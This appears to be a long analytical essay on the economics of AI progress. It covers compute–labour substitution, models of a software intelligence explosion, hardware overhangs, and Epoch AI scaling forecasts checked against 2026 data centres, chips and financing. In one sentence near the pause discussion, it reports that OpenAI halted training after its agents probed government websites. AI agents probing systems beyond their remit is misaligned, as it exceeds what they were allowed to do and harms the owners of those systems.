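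In the first row, 100 times the labour gives an output of 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98. More labour shrinks only the second term, so output can never exceed 1 / 0.5 = 2. Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, but the ceiling rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1. At an elasticity of 0.8, the ceiling is a 16-fold speed-up.

AI researchers also need chips to run on. If a developer moves half the chips from experiments to AI researchers and gets 10,000 times as much labour, an elasticity of 0.5 means that output is multiplied by 1 / (0.5/0.5 + 0.5/10,000), or almost exactly 1, so the extra labour only makes up for the lost experiments. With an elasticity of 1, the same switch would multiply output by 71.

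### What four companies' budgets show

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and the price of compute from what cloud companies charge for chips. Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would make compute and labour very good substitutes.

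However, a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so the experiments may have to grow with the models. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which the input is the number of experiments near the size of the leading models, calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. Their model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is within the margin of error of zero, which would mean that neither input can make up for the other, as with drivers and lorries.

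The two versions give different results because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If compute halves in price and the leading models use four times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs twice as much. Wages took a shrinking share of the companies' research budgets, and compute took a growing share. If the relevant price is that of compute, the companies were replacing labour with something that was getting cheaper. If it is the price of a large experiment, they were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive even faster than labour, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

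Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so it is unsurprising that the companies appear unable to replace them. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 took nine times as much compute as its final training runs. A constant error would not matter, but the ratio may well have changed over ten years.

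The estimate of 2.58 also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, where there is a ceiling.

Useful experiments may not have to grow with the largest models, since researchers already use scaling laws to predict large training runs from small ones. But in the second version of the model, a fixed advantage of this kind isn't enough to escape the bottleneck. A team that can learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many, but it gets that increase only once. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help either, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the full-size model by the same factor.

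### When each improvement pays for the next

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI progress could speed up dramatically without new chips. Once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, better software lets a developer run more or better AI researchers on the same machines, and these researchers improve the software further. But good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

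Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express this contest in a formula that leaves out any shortage of compute or data:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is the research labour, λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one needs, and slows down if r is below 1.

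For illustration, take β = 1 and suppose that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months:

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 10 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 6 weeks | 15 days |

This is a true threshold, even if capability itself rises smoothly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar quantity and calls it a reproduction number, as in an epidemic. This number need not pass 1 at any particular level of capability. A developer could cross the threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, much as the Chicago reactor looked the same when k passed 1. Rapid progress doesn't prove that a developer has crossed it, because buying more chips can also speed up progress.

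Chan and colleagues take their values from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. For two of the fields, the 90 percent interval extends well below 1. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

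A λ of 1.40 looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although people working at the same time often duplicate one another's efforts. For this reason, Whitfill and Wu assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, there is no acceleration. Chan and colleagues also point out that the estimates come from years of rapid growth in compute. Some of the gains credited to research may have depended on that growth, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

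Even with a high r, training time could slow the loop. Training a leading model can take three months or more, so if a doubling took 15 days, a developer could not train a new model from scratch for each one. It would have to keep improving the same model through post-training, or find ways to train much faster. Eth and Davidson conclude that workarounds for long training runs and costly experiments could still allow a runaway loop. Tadepalli's conditions for self-acceleration don't settle this, because Tadepalli leaves out bottlenecks in experiments and training runs.

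This kind of loop can't go on forever, because r must fall below 1 as software approaches its physical limits. The distance to those limits partly determines how much faster AI gets before then. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models this distance and the first jump in speed when AI takes over the research.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add a slower feedback loop, in which more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for further research in many fields, including hardware. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. A singularity here means that output becomes infinite in a finite time. No real economy can do that, so the result is better read as very fast growth until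 something outside the model stops it. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change the result if AI takes over the others fast enough. But this loop turns labour into compute by paying for factories, which take years to build.

### How close developers are to the threshold

The formula above assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether its present, partial help is already enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their calculation amounts to this:

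1. Comparing models, ten times the compute goes with about 15 more points on the index. They assume that algorithms ten times as efficient would add the same.
2. The efficiency of algorithms and the effort that went into research have both roughly tripled each year. Making algorithms ten times as efficient therefore takes about ten times the research effort.
3. For progress to sustain itself, a gain of 15 points must raise research effort tenfold. This is about 15 percent per point.

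Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. That is a gain of 9 percent per point, compounded, well short of the threshold, which would have required them to become about 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain on engineering tasks overstates the gain in research as a whole, which also needs compute.

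The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms have improved tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, and research effort has only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the engineers' figure would exceed it. But within the Llama families that Ho and colleagues studied, ten times the compute added only about 9 points, and that slope raises the threshold to about 26 percent. Cunningham and colleagues are probably right that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, because the 9 percent figure is so generous, but their margin is much less certain than it looks.

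AI's contribution is also growing quickly. At Anthropic, AI did 1 percent of research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently thinks machine labour is worth a good deal of compute that could have gone to experiments, though the share may have started very low. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

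METR's finding that Anthropic's models have recently improved about 1.9 times as fast as before is consistent with this, but it can't show that the threshold has been crossed, because developers were also adding chips and staff during that time. A clean test would hold both constant and check whether progress still sped up, but no company has an incentive to run one. The next best option would be for developers to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AIs that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much developers spend on running these AIs.

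The condition may also hold for a while and then fail. Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, shows that the effect of AI on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If the cost of training a model has two equal parts and AI can reduce only one, training will still cost at least half as much as before. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its top speed can't get more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth to come in spurts, as AI exhausts the easy improvements and further gains depend on progress on the others.

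Compute can hold back progress even if researchers need no large experiments. Some algorithms save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms stop helping altogether once they are too advanced for the size of the training run. A million AI researchers might then discover excellent methods that help only after the developer has bought more chips.

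Progress might also accelerate only in programming, mathematics and other work that software can check. The threshold in the formula concerns only abilities useful in AI research, so crossing it would not by itself mean that early AGI was near.

### Chips that wait for an algorithm

A hardware overhang is a stock of chips that could run a much more capable system if anyone knew how to write the software. The possibility of an overhang is a serious objection to the idea that early AGI will arrive gradually and in small numbers. If the decisive algorithm comes late, its owner could start a huge number of copies almost at once, without waiting for new factories and power stations.

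Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the overhang by applying Epoch AI's method for counting digital workers to AI research. On a test of such research, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If a system as good as an expert researcher needed the same number, OpenAI's output of about 10¹³ tokens a day would match the work of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, so if the advance came three years later, there would be about 36 times as many chips. Genewein and colleagues note that better algorithms have the same effect as more chips, so algorithms that reduce the compute needed to run models would add to the overhang if they also worked for the new system.

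The estimate assumes that the new system is no more expensive to run than today's models, although new abilities have tended to be expensive at first. If the new system needed 100 times as many tokens, the estimate would fall from 20 million researchers to 200,000. That is still far more than any laboratory employs, so high running costs weaken the objection but don't remove it.

The advance would also have to be large and come in one step. On Christiano's argument for gradual progress, developers would normally already be using weaker versions of the algorithm, unless it does nothing until its last part is in place. Even an algorithm like that would have to run well on chips designed for present models. If it needs a new model trained from scratch, months will pass before the first copy starts work.

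Finally, the chips are already in use. To start 20 million researchers, OpenAI would have to turn away customers whose payments help finance the chips. The obstacle is financial rather than physical, since a data centre can load a different model within hours. If the new copies were worth much more than the old work, OpenAI would probably make the switch, and customers might want the new system anyway.

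An overhang is most plausible when current models lack only one important part, such as long-term memory. If someone found a mechanism that worked with existing models and added little to their running costs, developers could give it to millions of copies within weeks. The effect on AI research is harder to predict. A laboratory that went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would have 10,000 times the labour. With the same compute for experiments, its output would double if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, and increase 100 times if it is 1.

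## Which limit is reached first as AI is scaled up

Extra researchers, human or machine, can make better use of scarce chips, but a developer that wants each model to be several times larger than the last will still run short of something. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* forecast what that would be, and enough has happened since to check the forecast.

### A ceiling for each input

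Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be in 2030 if power were the only limit, then did the same for chips, data and latency. It assigned a range to each uncertain quantity, such as 30 to 100 percent annual growth in chip production, and sampled values from these ranges many times. A run must stay within all four limits, so the lowest one determines its maximum size.

| Input | What one developer could use in 2030 | Largest training run |
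|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | the equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, counting pictures and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | about nine months of training steps in a row | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Together, these limits would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Power is the limit most likely to be reached first, followed by chips. The largest runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six years of fourfold annual growth would bring them to that size. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the trend could probably continue until 2030. A run that large would need about 6 gigawatts of power and the equivalent of almost 20 million H100 chips.

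The range for data is so wide partly because nobody knows how much a model learns from a picture or a second of video. Epoch AI counted each as 22 tokens of text but considered anything from 2 to 290 possible.

### The forecast against late 2026

Power for AI has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. AI data centres in North America had about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023, and the forecast's central case was that American ones would reach 30 gigawatts in 2030. At that rate, they would have had about 9 gigawatts by late November 2026. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, most of them in the United States, had 15.7 gigawatts for their computers by then. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American sites will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, so they could reach the 2030 figure about three years early.

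The supply of chips is also ahead of the pace the trend requires. The world had the equivalent of 1.5 to 3.5 million H100s at the start of 2024 and 20 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that the world would need about 100 million by 2030 for one laboratory to get enough chips for a training run that keeps up with the trend. If the stock grows 2.3-fold a year, it will pass 100 million around the end of 2027.

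The forecast was for single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. Colossus 2 has overtaken New Carlisle as the largest site, with 1.246 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, a site would reach 5 gigawatts in mid-2028, but the largest project on Epoch AI's list will have less than half that by then. Growth will slow unless companies announce larger projects soon.

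Some sites are also late. Epoch AI had expected five sites to pass 1 gigawatt, including cooling and other overheads, during 2026. Meta's Prometheus was due to reach that level in May but was still at roughly 880 megawatts in November.

Known training runs have fallen behind the trend, which implied a run of about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. The largest on Epoch AI's list in July was still Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers may have kept larger runs secret. If they haven't, the largest run would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) concerns an earlier milestone, 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027.

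Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second each, they could do 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, ten times the compute used to train Grok 4, so a lack of chips at one site doesn't explain the gap.

The main reason is probably how developers divide their chips. The 2024 forecast assumed that the leading company would have a third of all AI capacity and use 80 percent of it for one training run, or 26 percent of the total. But Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had only 10 to 15 percent of all capacity at the end of 2025, and about half of OpenAI's compute that year went to serving users. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a leading training run used about 2.5 percent of installed capacity while it lasted.

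The forecast was therefore too low on supply and much too high on the share of it used in a single run. Its main conclusion, that power and chips would allow the trend to continue, looks sound so far. No known run has come close to either limit, so it is still untested whether power would stop a single run before chips do.

Deliberate pauses also held training back in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI said it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. These pauses were too short to explain why Grok 4 still held the record a year after its release, but they show that growth in training can slow even when a developer hasn't reached a physical limit.

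### What Epoch AI changed in 2025

In September 2025, Epoch AI updated its 2024 forecast in *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It projected that the largest training run in 2030 would take about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the earlier figure, but draw about 10 gigawatts instead of 6. Run length is one likely reason for the higher power estimate, because a run that lasts a third as long needs three times the power for the same compute. The 2024 forecast assumed that runs would become three times as long as the 72-day run for Llama 3.1, but *AI in 2030* noted reports that leading runs had settled at around two months.

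If training runs stop getting longer, compute may also grow more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, measured in orders of magnitude. Without that third, fourfold yearly growth would fall to about 2.5-fold unless developers added chips faster.

*AI in 2030* treats data as less of a constraint. It expects that developers could exhaust public text before 2027, but that pictures, video and model-generated text can fill the gap. For example, the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1 started from an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-supplied problems, and the model generated trillions of tokens while working on them.

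The update treats investment as a key uncertainty. A computing cluster for the largest run of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, and investors would have to commit the money before they knew what the model could do.

### The case for a slowdown

Epoch AI also argued in 2025 that growth in compute would soon slow because larger projects take longer to build. Its estimates of these lead times were:

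| What the developer has to do | Spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

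Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors don't know whether a much larger system will be profitable, so they prefer to fund one step, wait for the results and then decide on the next. Longer lead times make them wait longer at every step. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that value had been growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the delays to push this back to about 2035.

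This argument concerns a laboratory's whole stock of chips. The largest training run could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if it used a larger share of them. Builders can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed the first Colossus site in 122 days.

The slowdown hasn't appeared yet. OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, which is faster growth than before. But $50 billion a year is well below the level at which the longest lead times apply.

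*Slowdown After 2028* bases its case for a slowdown on limits to spending. The computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. Cheaper computation accounts for a factor of about 1.4, and higher spending for most of the rest. If spending on one system keeps growing at its past rate, it will rise from about $25 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. According to the post, the last figure is out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stopped growing, computing power would grow only 1.4-fold a year. It would have increased about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

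The post's near-term projections have been fairly accurate. It projected that OpenAI's site in Abilene would reach 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP per second in 2026, and Epoch AI's current estimate comes to about 1.0 × 10²¹.

The post may overstate the long-term slowdown. One commenter estimated growth from the supply of chips instead of budgets. He expected factories to make 1.3 times as many chips each year, even after investment levels off, and each year's chips to be 1.2 times as fast. Together these give 1.56-fold annual growth, which would shorten the 22 years to 17. Chipmakers could also cut their prices. The post's author replied that removing their entire profit would lower the cost of a system by about 60 percent at most, a one-time change that would save less than three years.

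Another commenter expected AI progress to lag behind compute, because developers need time to learn how to use larger systems well. He thought that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not look much slower until 2031 or 2032.

### Revenue and borrowing in 2026

The investment boom has continued. The four largest cloud companies' capital spending rose from $224 billion in 2024 to $413 billion in 2025, and Quartz (2026) reports projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach about $420 billion in May 2028, three times the cost of that year's $140 billion training system.

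Higher revenue may not bring profit, though. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that the more customers a laboratory wins, the more it has to spend on chips to serve them. Companies also have to pay for the chips before most of the revenue arrives.

AI companies increasingly borrow to pay for compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for a project that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the debt pays for over a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic leases. Broadcom, a supplier of the systems, agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt carries 5.75 percent interest, while $4.5 billion of unprotected debt carries 8.5 percent. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate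 limit on growth.

The Information argues the opposite, that capital is already the main bottleneck. It cites Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the 10 gigawatts that *AI in 2030* projects for the largest run would cost $500 billion, more than twice what *AI in 2030* gives as the cost of the cluster.

Epoch AI has the better evidence for 2026, since lenders supplied the money and some accepted Anthropic's risk directly. But borrowing makes the growth more fragile. Epoch AI found that the capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Supplier guarantees also help less in a general slump, because Broadcom and Google would lose AI business just as they had to pay. Money could therefore become the tightest limit much more suddenly than power or chips could.

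### How far slower compute would delay longer tasks

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what such a slowdown would do to AI's abilities. METR's 50 percent time horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at fairly steady exponential rates until 2025. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and algorithms improve only as fast as the compute for experiments allows. Slower growth in compute then hurts twice, through smaller training runs and through weaker algorithms. The result is a simple proportion:

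future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth).

If the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model by comparing Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 systems of different sizes. Within each family, developers had used nearly the same methods. The time horizon rose about as the model predicts over four orders of magnitude of compute, although the largest systems did somewhat worse than expected.

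They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending plans, as the press reported them in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. Systems would first complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay at 80 percent reliability would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them must come after the slowdown begins. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, as it may have for the largest Llama and Qwen models, the delay for one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability grows from two years to seven.

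The model rules out AI research that speeds itself up, because it treats compute as the only input to better algorithms. Adding human researchers as an input barely changes the result, since halving the growth of compute would still cut horizon growth by about 45 percent. But adding AI researchers could change the result substantially if their numbers grew much faster than human staff.

The time horizon has also grown faster than the model predicts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, doubling every six months, while most recent estimates have the time horizon doubling about every four months. The forecast dates are therefore probably too late, but a slowdown could still cause a long delay. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, which would take two years at seven months per doubling or 14 months at four. If the growth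 rate halved, it would take four years or 27 months, respectively.

### How the bottleneck moves

The table of lead times shows how the tightest limit changes with scale. A laboratory that needed a few million dollars' worth of computing could rent it almost at once, so money was its only limit. A laboratory spending a billion had to wait for chips, and one spending ten billion had to wait for a building and its power supply. A laboratory spending hundreds of billions would run short of chips again, because making enough of them would require new factories.

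The rate of growth determines which physical limits matter after that. The table below starts from Grok 4 in July 2025 and gives the year the largest run would reach each size.

| Size of run | 4-fold growth a year | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, within reach of a $140 billion system in 2028 | 2028 | 2030 | 2039 |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the 2024 forecast for 2030 | 2029 | 2032 | 2043 |
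| 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the median chip ceiling for 2030 | 2030 | 2033 | 2047 |
| 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, about where the latency wall lies | 2033 | 2037 | 2057 |

With fourfold growth, power companies and chipmakers would have only three or four years to supply a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so either could easily delay it. With 1.4-fold growth, they would have until the 2040s. In that case, money would be the main limit, and a power shortage for the largest run would be unlikely. The latency wall matters in the 2030s only if investors keep paying for rapid growth and the supply of chips and power keeps up.

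Data's place in this order depends on how well models learn from generated text and from their own attempts at problems.

### The largest run and the number of copies

A limit on the largest training run may not limit how many copies of a model can run at once. Training a model requires suitable data, time for many sequential steps and fast links between chips. Separate copies of a finished model need no new training data and little contact with one another. An operator with ten unconnected 100-megawatt sites could run about 1.4 million copies of the model in the earlier example, as many as at a single gigawatt site. Training one very large model across the ten sites would be much harder.

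The number of copies can also be the tighter limit. In April 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand, so paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Yet a single site, Colossus 2, already has enough chips for a training run far larger than any known one. Such a shortage may come from a bad guess about demand, since laboratories often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have. They risk losing money on idle chips if they buy too much and losing customers to a competitor if they buy too little.

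A developer can partly substitute training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, because a better-trained model needs less computation to do a job equally well. Epoch AI estimates that ten times the training compute cuts the inference compute needed by roughly a factor of ten. A developer that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could therefore do the same work with 10 units on each, or 20 in total instead of 101. This is a strong reason to keep training larger models even when chips for serving customers are short. Developers that can't get enough power or fast links for a larger training run can still install more chips at other sites and run the existing model for longer on each task.
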